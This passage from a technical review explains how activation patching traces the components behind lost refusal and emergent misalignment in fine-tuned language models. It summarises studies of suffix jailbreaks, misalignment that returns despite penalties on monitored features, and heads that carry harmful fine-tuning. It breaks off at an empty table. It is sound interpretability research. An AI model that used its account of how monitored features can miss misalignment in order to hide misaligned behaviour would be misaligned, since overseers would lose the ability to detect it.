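When a suffix or a system prompt removes a behaviour, the two runs use the same weights and different text. If fine-tuning removed it, researchers can instead run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. *Weight Patching* uses this form of activation patching to study instruction following, and *Alignment is Localized* (2025) applies it layer by layer to a base model and its tuned version. The latter's score compares the log-probabilities of two complete replies, so it doesn't depend only on the first word.

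*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, points out that when one model runs on two prompts, its activations are identical at every position before the first token that differs, so patching those positions changes nothing. Two models with different weights can differ from the first token onwards, even on the same prompt. Using the same prompt also means their positions always line up, so researchers don't have to match prompt lengths.

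A component's output can differ between two models because its own weights differ or because its inputs do, and copying the output does not separate these causes. *Weight Patching* tests the weights directly by copying one component's weights from the specialised model into the base model and running it on the same text. If this recovers the internal state associated with the behaviour, the component's own weights contribute to that state. A component that only passes on an upstream signal could score highly in activation patching and poorly in this test.

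Guo and colleagues patched activations between two models to study a loss of refusal. They gave chat models extra safety training, which brought the attack success rate to 0%. Fine-tuning these models on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate to 59.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 67.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Copying the safe model's residual stream into the fine-tuned model at the decision position, after the final layer, restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. The reverse patch turned the safe model's margin negative.

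The 96.9% is weak evidence for Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the final layer's computation is the dominant cause. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after the final layer, so patching in a clean state there must restore nearly everything, wherever the damage began. Comparing this figure with how much patching an earlier layer restores is more informative.

### Sufficient and necessary, for a given pair of runs

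If a denoising patch restores refusal, the clean activation was sufficient to bring it back in the changed run. If a noising patch removes refusal, refusal in the clean run depended on that activation keeping its clean value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that neither result implies the other.

Both results also depend on which two runs are compared. One of their examples contrasts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that treat the two people differently, but not components that recognise a political leader or expect a country as the answer, since those do the same thing in both runs. Likewise, patching between a harmful request with and without a suffix finds what the suffix changed. Patching a component that refusal depends on will have no effect if the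 suffix did not change that component's output.

In another of their examples, an invented circuit, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". The changed prompt consists of random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, which is sufficient by itself because its value from the clean run already includes the results of the earlier steps. A single patch that restores refusal may therefore be well downstream of where the two runs first diverged.

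### AND and OR arrangements

Suppose two components, A and B, determine whether a model refuses. Each has its clean value (1) in the clean run and its changed value (0) in the changed run. In an AND arrangement, the result is 1 (refusal) only if both components are 1, and in an OR arrangement, it is 1 if either component is.

| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
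| Changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed, A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Changed, B denoised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, B noised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND column, each noising patch removes refusal, but neither denoising patch restores it. A researcher who tried only single denoising patches on a fine-tuned model could therefore conclude that no upstream component matters, even though fine-tuning had altered two components that are both needed for refusal. In the OR column, each denoising patch restores refusal and neither noising patch removes it.

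Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the case where the contributions of A and B sum, which both methods detect. They classify a connection as part of an AND arrangement if only noising detects it, an OR arrangement if only denoising does, and a sum if both do. In their experiments, OR arrangements typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND arrangements often linked different functions that were all needed.

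Real components need not fall into three neat types. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the noising effect of a component equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term:

I = clean − (A denoised) − (A noised) + changed

For the table above, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. It gives 0 for a plain sum. The term measures how much the effect of one component depends on the state of the rest. It can take any value in a real network.

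Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their noising and denoising effects to see how much the interaction term matters. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings were almost the same (correlation 0.996). On a task about names, the correlation was 0.919 when the changed prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated ones. In a larger model it fell to 0.15. The upper limit on the interaction's size shrinks when the patched component, or everything that bypasses it, differs less between the runs. The choice between noising and denoising therefore matters less when the prompts are closely matched, at least on these tasks, none of which involved refusal.

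The metric can also make two components look like an AND when their effects are additive. In the earlier hidden-coordinate example, restoring p alone recovers 7/13 of the lost margin, and restoring q alone recovers the other 6/13. Neither patch alone makes the margin positive, so someone who recorded only whether the model refused would see no effect from either and wrongly infer that the components interact.

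### When every patch works and no ablation does

Ablation removes a component's contribution, whereas patching replaces it with its value from another run. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the two can give opposite answers about the same components. In his idealised model, each component adds an amount to a total, and the sign of the total decides between two answers. His construction works for any number of components from two upwards. With two, and with refusal as the answer for a positive total, it looks like this:

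| State | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | +1 | +1 | +2 | refusal |
| Changed run | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | compliance |
| Changed run, component 1 patched | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | refusal |
| Changed run, component 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | compliance |

Component 2 behaves the same way, so patching any one component flips the decision, but ablating any one does not. A patch moves the total by the difference between the component's values in the two runs, here 1.5. An ablation moves it by the size of the component's value in the changed run, here 0.5. Neither amount limits the other, so a component that writes −3 in both runs would have a large ablation effect and no patching effect.

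Ablating suspected components one at a time in the changed model may therefore never restore refusal, even if patching a clean value into any one of them would. The theorem assumes that components don't respond to one another, so this mismatch arises even without self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed one.

Khemais also connects this situation with patches that overshoot the clean run, but the construction doesn't produce overshoot. Each patch recovers 1.5 of a difference of 3, a restoration score of 0.5, and the score is lower with more components.

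### Choices that alter the result

To change the input, some researchers replace key words with similar ones, and others add random noise to the words' embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, certain attention heads copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise added, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

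This disruption made clean activations less effective. Restoring the outputs of the heads that guide the name-copying heads brought back the full logit difference (a score of 1.04) after word replacement, but only 0.49 of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise creates inputs unlike anything in training and breaks mechanisms the experiment is meant to study. They recommend replacing words where possible.

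The result also depends on which words change. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", patching found at most one of the three main name-copying heads, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they altered the other two names instead. In a refusal experiment, replacing "bomb" with "shed" changes both the topic and the harmfulness of a request, so patching would pick up components that respond to either.

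Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the behaviour. In the changed runs of the names task, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda therefore missed a head known to harm performance when they measured probability, but detected it when they used the logit difference.

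The logit difference can also mislead, because a changed model usually gives the wrong answer a high logit. A patch that merely damages the model and flattens its predictions will therefore look like a partial repair. In the worked example, a patch that left both words with equal logits would score (0 + 8) / 13, or 0.62, without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's logit separately. For refusal, generating some full replies would also expose this error.

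Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at each token of the subject in factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Patching several adjacent layers at once typically gave a peak effect at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects, so a result for a block of layers may not hold for any single layer in it.

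### An instruction that sometimes backfires

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, applied patching to a simple instruction that often fails. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to answer a question with one word, and the prompt either forbade the expected answer ("Do not use the word 'Paris'") or did not mention it. Rana took 125 prompts where the ban had worked and 125 where it had failed. One layer at a time, he replaced the residual stream at the decision position in the run with the ban with the stream from the run without the ban. The table shows how much each patch changed the forbidden word's probability.

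| Layers | Ban had failed | Ban had worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
| 20–23 | −0.05 to −0.14 | +0.01 to +0.06 |
| 24–25 | −0.14 to −0.15 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| 26–27 | −0.11 to −0.14 | +0.24 to +0.38 |

On prompts where the ban had worked, replacing the late state at that position is a noising experiment, and it shows that the state was necessary for suppressing the word. On prompts where the ban had failed, the same replacement made the word less likely, so the ban had on average made it more likely. Replacing the state at early layers had no effect because the words of the ban are at other positions, where later attention heads can still attend to them.

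Layer 27 is the last layer, so replacing the stream there reproduces the output of the run without the ban. The +0.38 there is just the amount by which the ban had lowered the word's probability in the successful cases. Only the results from earlier layers add information about where that drop happened.

The negative sign for failures also depends on the sample. Rana grouped prompts into five levels by how strongly the model favoured the word before the ban, and drew equal numbers from each. But 438 of all 624 failures came from the highest level, where the ban had lowered the probability of the word's first token from 0.94 to 0.86. So on a typical failure, restoring the final state from the run without the ban would make the word a little more likely.

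### How a patch differs from steering

A full patch replaces the whole activation at a site with its value from the clean run. Activation addition shifts the activation along one direction by an amount the developer chooses. Several interventions fall between these two. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for a patch along one direction, which replaces the activation's projection onto that direction with the projection from the clean run and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* uses partial patches, which move the whole activation a set fraction of the way to its clean value.

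The table shows each of them applied to the changed run of the hidden-coordinate example, where p = −3 and q = −4, compared with p = 4 and q = 2 in the clean run. The margin is p + q − 1. Here h is the changed activation, h_c is the clean activation and r is the safety direction.

| Intervention | New activation | p | q | Margin | Restoration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | h − (h · r)r | 0 | −4 | −5 | 0.23 |
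| Activation addition, α = 7 | h + 7r | 4 | −4 | −1 | 0.54 |
| Patch along r | h + ((h_c − h) · r)r | 4 | −4 | −1 | 0.54 |
| Partial patch, halfway | 0.5h + 0.5h_c | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.50 |
| Full patch | h_c | 4 | 2 | +5 | 1 |

Adding the fixed vector and patching along r give the same result here only because the upstream change lowered p by 7 on this prompt. If it had lowered p by 3 on another prompt, the patch would add 3, but the fixed vector would still add 7. Neither method changes q. The full patch restores q even if nobody knows that q exists, but, like the patch along r, it needs a clean run for each prompt.

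## How is a changed projection traced to the components that caused it?

The projection at any layer is the sum of what earlier components wrote along the safety direction, so the search for a cause starts where the projection is wrong and works backwards. Direct attribution is quick and exact, but it covers only components that write along the direction themselves. Denoising needs a forward pass for every test, but it can also find components that act through others. A search that uses both has five steps:

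1. Record the projection after every layer in the clean and changed runs, and find where the two curves part.
2. At a layer after that point, split the difference between the runs by direct attribution.
3. Denoise the components with the largest shares, first singly and then in groups, and see how far the projection recovers.
4. Take whichever component restores the projection and repeat the search on its inputs.
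5. Check that the components found this way restore refusal itself, on prompts that played no part in the search.

Patching experiments usually measure the model's output, but Heimersheim and Nanda also allow internal measures, such as a projection or one head's attention to a word. They advise starting with the whole residual stream, then moving on to single components, and testing the connections between components last.

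### A worked example

Suppose that two attention heads, A and B, and two MLPs, C and E, all come before the layer where the projection has flipped. The numbers are invented. In the clean run,

p = 0.5 + 3 + 1 − 0.5 = +4

where the terms are what the embedding, A, B and C wrote along the direction. In the changed run,

p = 0.5 − 2 − 1 − 0.5 = −3

E comes first and writes only in directions perpendicular to r, so it doesn't appear in either sum. But A reads E's output, and B reads A's output. A writes +3 if E's output is clean and −2 otherwise, and B writes +1 if A's output is clean and −1 otherwise.

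| Component | Wrote in clean run | Wrote in changed run | Share of the loss by attribution | p after denoising it alone | Restoration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 of 7 | +4 | 1 |
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 of 7 | +4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 2 of 7 | −1 | 2/7 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 of 7 | −3 | 0 |

Attribution assigns 5 of the 7 lost points to A and the other 2 to B. C slightly reduces refusal, but by the same amount in both runs, so it accounts for none of the loss. Denoising B alone recovers only B's 2 points. Denoising A recovers all 7, because B then receives a clean input and returns to +1 without being patched.

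Denoising E also recovers everything, although attribution gave it no share. The projection curves in the first step would not have revealed E either, since they diverge at A's layer rather than E's. The cause therefore began no later than the layer where the curves diverge, and may have begun well before it.

The scores for E, A and B add up to more than 2. The score for E already includes the effects of A and B, so the scores aren't shares of the change in the projection.

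After A has restored the projection, the fourth step is to treat A's output as the new target and find which inputs moved it from 3 to −2. If A is an attention head, researchers can denoise its queries, keys and values separately. The change affected where the head attends if clean queries or keys restore its output, and what it copies if clean values do. With the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied, one would expect clean queries or keys to restore it.

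If the two runs use different prompts in the same model, the search ends at the tokens that differ. If they use the same prompt in two models, it ends at a component that receives the same inputs in both runs but produces different outputs, since that difference must come from the component's own weights.

Patching a single component would fail in this example if A depended on clean outputs from both E and another component, F. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten candidates form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups of any size. Adding components to the patch one at a time, in order of their attributed share, takes fewer tests but can leave out a component like E, whose share is zero. Denoising whole layers first, whatever their share, reduces that risk.

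The last step is necessary because restoring the projection doesn't always restore the refusal, as the hidden-coordinate problem showed. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend searching with prompts that differ only narrowly, then confirming the result on a wide range of prompts. They also describe a stricter test, in which everything outside the suspected set is noised in the clean run to see whether the behaviour persists.

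*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) is a good example of testing patches on held-out questions, although it does not study refusal. The researchers used 128 questions from one benchmark to choose one layer for each token position, then kept those layers fixed when they ran the patches on 512 questions from another benchmark. One control added a random change of the same size as the patch, and another replaced an activation with itself, which should have no effect unless the code has an error.

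### Reading a layer sweep

A layer sweep applies the same kind of patch at each layer in turn and plots the restoration score. The curve can mean very different things depending on which two runs the researchers compare and which token positions they patch.

When two prompts run through the same model, copying the clean state at every position gives a score of 1 at any layer, because the later weights are unchanged. Sweeping across layers therefore gives no information about where the change began.

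One exception to this rule is Gemma-4-E4B. Its last 18 of 42 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers, as *Language models seek help* points out, so from layer 23 on, no later computation uses the states at any position except the last. Patching the other positions at those layers therefore cannot change the reused keys and values.

The rule also fails if the changed prompt has extra tokens with no counterpart in the clean one. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) put learned prefixes in front of logic problems to change a model's answers, then copied in the states from the run without a prefix. In one group of 24 Gemma cases, copying the states for all the original prompt tokens at a late layer gave a restoration score of 0.786. The score presumably stayed below 1 because later layers could still attend to the prefix. An adversarial suffix that lengthens the prompt would cause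 the same problem.

Copying only the answer token at that layer gave 0.012. A patch at the decision position shows the layer at which information arrives there, not where the model computed it. Suppose a model detects at layer 8, on the last word of the instruction, that a request is harmful, and a head at layer 14 copies this information to the decision position. A sweep of the decision position would show no effect through layer 13 and a jump at layer 14.

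The information can also arrive gradually across layers. In Rana's experiment with forbidden words, patching any single layer's attention output at the decision position changed the word's probability by at most 0.10, far less than patching the whole late state could.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) ran its sweep between harmful and harmless prompts. This locates the layers that carry the difference between the two kinds of prompt in a given model, but not the layers where a model lost its refusal behaviour.

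When two models run on the same prompt, patching every position becomes informative, because the layers after the patch still have the changed weights. Suppose fine-tuning altered only layers 5 and 12 of a 20-layer model. The refusal margin was +5 before fine-tuning. The change at layer 5 lowers it by 4 points and the change at layer 12 lowers it by 6, leaving −5.

| Clean state copied at all positions after | Refusal margin | Restoration score |
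|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | −5 | 0 |
| Layer 8 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Layer 12 or later | +5 | 1 |

Steering restores refusal only when applied from layer 12 onwards, the last altered layer that matters, although 40% of the loss arose at layer 5. A sweep that recorded only whether the model refused would miss layer 5's contribution. The recovery point marks where the damage ends, so the recovery at layers 15 to 18 that Lee and colleagues found in Llama does not rule out damage at earlier layers.

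If the patch covers only the decision position, the score stays low until the patch comes after the last important altered layer and after the needed information has reached that position. At the final layer, this patch restores nearly everything in either comparison, as it did for Guo and colleagues.

### Which positions carry a fine-tuned behaviour?

A sweep over positions can be as useful as one over layers. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped the stored keys and values of prompt tokens between an original model and a fine-tuned one, at all layers at once. Information about the prompt reaches later tokens only through these stored vectors. If the original model behaves like the fine-tuned one after the swap, the behaviour depends on how the fine-tuned model processed the prompt, and generating the reply does not require the fine-tuned weights.

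The researchers trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, including refusing harmless prompts. The original model also refused these prompts when given the fine-tuned model's stored prompt, and the fine-tuned model mostly stopped refusing when given the original's. Sycophancy and emergent misalignment also transferred substantially. On Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the model fine-tuned on medical data gave misaligned answers in 7.2% of cases. The original model gave none by itself, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when the fine-tuned model supplied the keys and values for both prompt and reply. Skills such as extracting structured data mostly did not transfer and remained in the fine-tuned model's weights.

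Much of the effect came from a few positions, including tokens of the chat template and the system prompt. For sycophancy and misalignment, adding the last prompt token to the swap often made a large difference. These tokens were identical in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning makes the model encode the behaviour at those positions. A search for a flipped projection should therefore include template positions as well as harmful words.

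This study examined a refusal that training had added, so a lost refusal might behave differently. The fine-tuned models also seemed to rely less on the stored prompt when training used higher learning rates or updated all the weights.

### Following one path at a time

In the worked example, denoising A restores 7 points, but that figure combines what A wrote itself with what B wrote in response. Path patching separates the two by letting a patch affect one chosen receiver while holding other routes fixed.

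*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name, used four forward passes to measure a sending head's effect on a receiver. The first two passes store the activations for the original prompt and a second prompt. The third gives the sending head its value from the second prompt, holds every other head at its original output, and stores the resulting input to the receiver. The fourth runs the original prompt again, replacing only the receiver's input with the stored one.

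In a denoising version of the example, the changed run is the original. With B frozen, restoring A's clean output raises the projection to 0.5 + 3 − 1 − 0.5 = +2, a gain of 5 points. Sending A's clean output only to B raises it to −1, a gain of 2. Direct attribution gave the same amounts, because the direct path from a component to the projection is what the component writes along r. Restoring E's clean output adds nothing through its direct path and all 7 points through its path via A.

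Heimersheim and Nanda use this method to distinguish mediation from amplification. In mediation, A affects the projection only through B, so A's direct path contributes nothing to it. Here A also writes directly along the direction and B adds to the effect, which is amplification. Denoising A as a whole doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it gives the same result in both.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applied path patching repeatedly, working backwards from the output. It first found the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then the heads that fed those, and so on. The same procedure could start from a projection instead of the logits. However, both studies let the MLPs recompute during the third pass, so a "direct" path from one head to another can run through MLPs in between.

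### Replacing patches with gradients

Exhaustive patching is too expensive at fine detail. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, and each would need its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. For denoising, the estimated effect of replacing an activation a is

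estimate = (a_clean − a_changed) · ∂M/∂a

where M is the output measure or the projection, and the gradient comes from the changed run. Despite the similar name, attribution patching differs from direct attribution, because the gradient includes effects that pass through later components. It would detect E.

The estimate assumes that M varies linearly between the changed value and the clean one. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared such estimates with the effects of real patches on connections between components and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice the true effects.

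Kramár and colleagues identified two ways the method misses important components. The first is saturated attention. Suppose a suffix has lowered a head's attention score for the harmful instruction from +2 to −6, relative to a single alternative. Restoring the score would raise the attention weight from 0.002 to 0.88, but the weight barely changes with the score near −6, so the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.02. Their correction computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them, which adds less compute than two forward passes.

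The estimate can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component has a direct effect of +5 and an indirect effect of −4.5, the total is 0.5. A 10% error in the indirect effect could reduce the estimated total to 0.05 and drop the component far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. They use the estimates as a filter, then confirm the highest-ranked components with real patches and patch random groups of the others to estimate how much the filter might have missed.

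How much saturated attention matters probably depends on what changed the projection. In tests reported in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of patching a whole state. Gradients are less suited to a suffix that works by drawing attention away from the instruction.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error of attribution patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. They trace most of it to non-linear responses later in the network rather than at the patched component. This is consistent with the finding on saturation because the two results concern different components. Many of the misses there involved queries and keys, which feed straight into attention, whereas Zhang and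 Wang tested the outputs of heads and MLPs.

They add a second-order term to the estimate:

corrected estimate = δ · ∇M + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change that the patch makes and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. The warning score is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the simple estimate. Its warning score was 1.32, above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it to 12th.

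In one test, correcting only the flagged components captured 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the correction helped least on the factual tasks, which had the largest errors (42 to 69%). A single correction removed less than a fifth of the error there. On one task it overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, although splitting it into five smaller steps lowered the error to 18%. All these tasks measured the probability of one next word, and none involved refusal, so any component that a conclusion depends on still needs to be checked with a real patch.

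### Looking for the source in the weights

Suppose the worked example compares two models and fine-tuning changed only E's weights. Denoising A's output restores the projection even though A's weights did not change. Copying A's original weights into the fine-tuned model would not change the projection, but copying E's would restore all 7 points.

*Weight Patching* applied its weight-copying test to individual attention heads and MLP neurons in pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. It scored each component by how much closer the copied weights moved the base model's activation to a direction for the instruction, such as one to write in capitals.

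On the capitals task, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly picked out neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The researchers conclude that the neurons supply the signal and the heads collect and route it. Tracing backward from the 20 highest-ranked heads led partly to the same neurons that weight patching had found. The overlap averaged about 35% across tasks and was 54 to 57% for the best-matching head.

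No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small set made it collapse suddenly. Testing neurons only one at a time could underestimate the effect of such a set, which is another reason to patch in groups.

Testing every neuron in the 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days of computing, while a gradient approximation took 28 seconds. The approximation found 49% of the top 1,000 neurons in that model and 80% in the smallest one. It also found about two thirds of the top 20 attention heads in every model.

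To trace a lost refusal, researchers would copy weights from the original model into the fine-tuned one, but *Weight Patching* did not test this. In the nearest result, Lee and colleagues repaired all the affected weight matrices together, so they did not identify a source. Weight patching also depends on its target direction, and would give low scores to weights that affect refusal only through a hidden coordinate.

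### Ranking heads by their effect on long replies

Most of these methods score a projection or one word, but behaviours such as sycophancy are spread over a whole reply. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score complete replies instead. They start from pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as instructions to plant a flower and instructions to plant a bomb, and record the model's reply to each. Then they run the first prompt with one head's output copied from the second, and compute

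indirect effect = log P(second reply) − log P(first reply)

Both probabilities come from the patched run on the first prompt. A high value means the head moves the model towards the second reply, which here is a refusal. After ranking all heads on 50 pairs, the researchers steer the highest-ranked ones together.

They compared this with choosing heads by gradient approximation, by linear classifiers (probes) and at random. The table gives the average success rate for difference-in-means steering over 120 combinations of dose and number of heads. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the wanted behaviour, relevance and fluency.

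| Behaviour and model | Patching | Gradient approximation | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inducing refusal, Qwen 14B | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Inducing refusal, OLMo 13B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Inducing refusal, SOLAR 10.7B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Reducing sycophancy, Qwen 14B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Reducing sycophancy, OLMo 13B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
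| Reducing sycophancy, SOLAR 10.7B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Patching did better than probes in five of the six cases, and the gradient approximation did almost as well as patching. The averages include many poor settings. With good settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time, except for refusal on SOLAR.

On new prompts from other datasets, the best settings induced refusal in 40 to 80% of cases but reduced sycophancy in only 10 to 30%. The sycophancy figure may be low because of the training pairs, in which the user loves a haiku in one prompt and hates it in the other. The vector may therefore make the model act as if the user disliked the work. A sycophantic model would then criticise the haiku to agree with the user, and would be as sycophantic as before.

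Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests but did not try to restore a lost refusal. The score could be used for this by copying head outputs from the clean run into the changed run and using the clean refusal as the second reply. Even if steering the chosen heads worked well, that would be weak evidence that they were the cause. On Qwen, steering every head at the lowest dose induced refusal in 94% of cases, slightly more than the best result from steering the top tenth of heads picked by patching.

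## Which upstream components have been found in models that lost a safety behaviour?

Researchers have searched for the components behind emergent misalignment, reasoning models' compliance with harmful requests, and the loss of refusal after fine-tuning on harmless data. Emergent misalignment is well suited to patching because the original model answers the same prompts safely and can provide the clean run. In studies of emergent misalignment, the directions point towards misalignment, so a higher projection onto them indicates less safe behaviour.

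### Misalignment that returned despite a penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment by holding a few internal features near their original values during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. After one pass through the data, about 40% of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. They compared the two models using a sparse autoencoder on the output of layer 20. They kept 20 features for which steering along the feature made the original model more misaligned and steering against it made the fine-tuned model less misaligned.

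They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty. For a feature k that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token of the reply is

λ · max(0, z_k − z_k,original)²

where z_k is the feature's activation in the new model and λ sets the strength. Features that fall with misalignment get the mirror image. The penalty is zero unless training moves a feature past its original value in the harmful direction. At the highest strength, misalignment fell to 2.8%, although 12% of the answers were incoherent. The effect needed many features at once. Misalignment dropped sharply when the penalty covered about 13 of them instead of 10, but penalising only the three extra features had little effect.

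The misalignment came back with longer training and reached about 32% after two passes through the data at λ = 3,000. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not returned, at least on the training text. This resembles the hidden-coordinate problem, in that a developer who monitored only those features at layer 20 could have seen almost no sign of the misalignment.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether the layers after layer 20, which the penalty doesn't reach, had learned to produce the misalignment themselves. They froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training, and the misalignment still returned. They also denoised the model that had reached 32% misalignment, replacing its whole state at layer 20 with the original model's state for every token as it generated the reply. This brought misalignment to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later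 layers kept their fine-tuned weights during this test but did not produce the misalignment from a clean state. The signal was therefore already present at layer 20, written by components in that layer or earlier.

A second patching experiment gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied clean states only for the prompt tokens, one layer at a time, and then let the model write its reply without further patches. Patching a layer before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or a later one. They call this "weak but consistent evidence" that early layers prepare the misaligned behaviour. But the design favours early layers. When writing its reply, the model reads the prompt through keys and values that each layer computes separately, and a patch after layer 28 changes only those of the last four layers. A late patch could therefore have little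 effect even if the late prompt states mattered.

So the cause lay at or before layer 20, where one would have steered, though the experiments don't identify any head or MLP in those layers. A new search at layer 20 of the 32% model found another 20 features that could still steer it, with an average score of 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. (The score adds the misalignment a feature can induce in the original model to the misalignment it can remove from the fine-tuned one.) When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised both sets during long training, misalignment stayed lower, which indicates that the original set had become incomplete.

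### Heads that carry the change

An informal experiment from August 2026 tested individual components of a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that gives bad medical advice. This version was made by training a small adapter on the output weights of an MLP. Out of the model's 784 attention heads and 224 slices of its MLPs, the researcher shortlisted the 200 that the adapter had changed most. The researcher copied each one's output from the original model into the fine-tuned one, then combined the best in a greedy search. The resulting set contained 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices.

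Copying those 17 outputs raised safe answers from 3 to 27 on 36 held-out medical questions, compared with 30 for the original model. Unsafe answers fell from 29 to 1. Removing a single direction from the fine-tuned model instead left 18 unsafe answers. A similar search on a Llama model raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original.

If the adapter changed only MLP weights, the 17 heads must have produced different outputs because they received different inputs. They would then be passing on a change that began in an earlier MLP, even though patching them repaired the model. But the shortlist ranked components by how much the adapter had changed them, which is hard to reconcile with the adapter leaving the heads' weights unchanged. The results also come from one training run per model, with another language model judging the answers. Patching the 17 heads raised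 the multiple-choice score used for the search by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random heads. But it also raised the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random heads, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with medical safety.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether different harmful training sets act through the same attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, with adapters on the attention and MLP weights. For each model, they defined the misalignment direction as the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned replies.

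They traced this direction at layer 23 of 36. On all ten harmless-looking test prompts, the fine-tuned models' states at that layer had moved towards the direction, and steering there made the models more misaligned. In the sports model, for example, misaligned replies rose from 30 to 48 out of 80. They then used noising, copying one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original at every token of the prompt. They measured how far the state at layer 23 moved along the direction, rather than how the model's output changed.

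In every model, the five heads with the largest effects, out of the 368 before layer 23, were in layers 17 to 22. Three of the five were the same in all three models, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. To test the effect on behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir reversed the patch and gave each fine-tuned model the original outputs of its five heads as it wrote its replies. The table gives the percentage of misaligned replies.

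| Fine-tuned on | No patch | Five chosen heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
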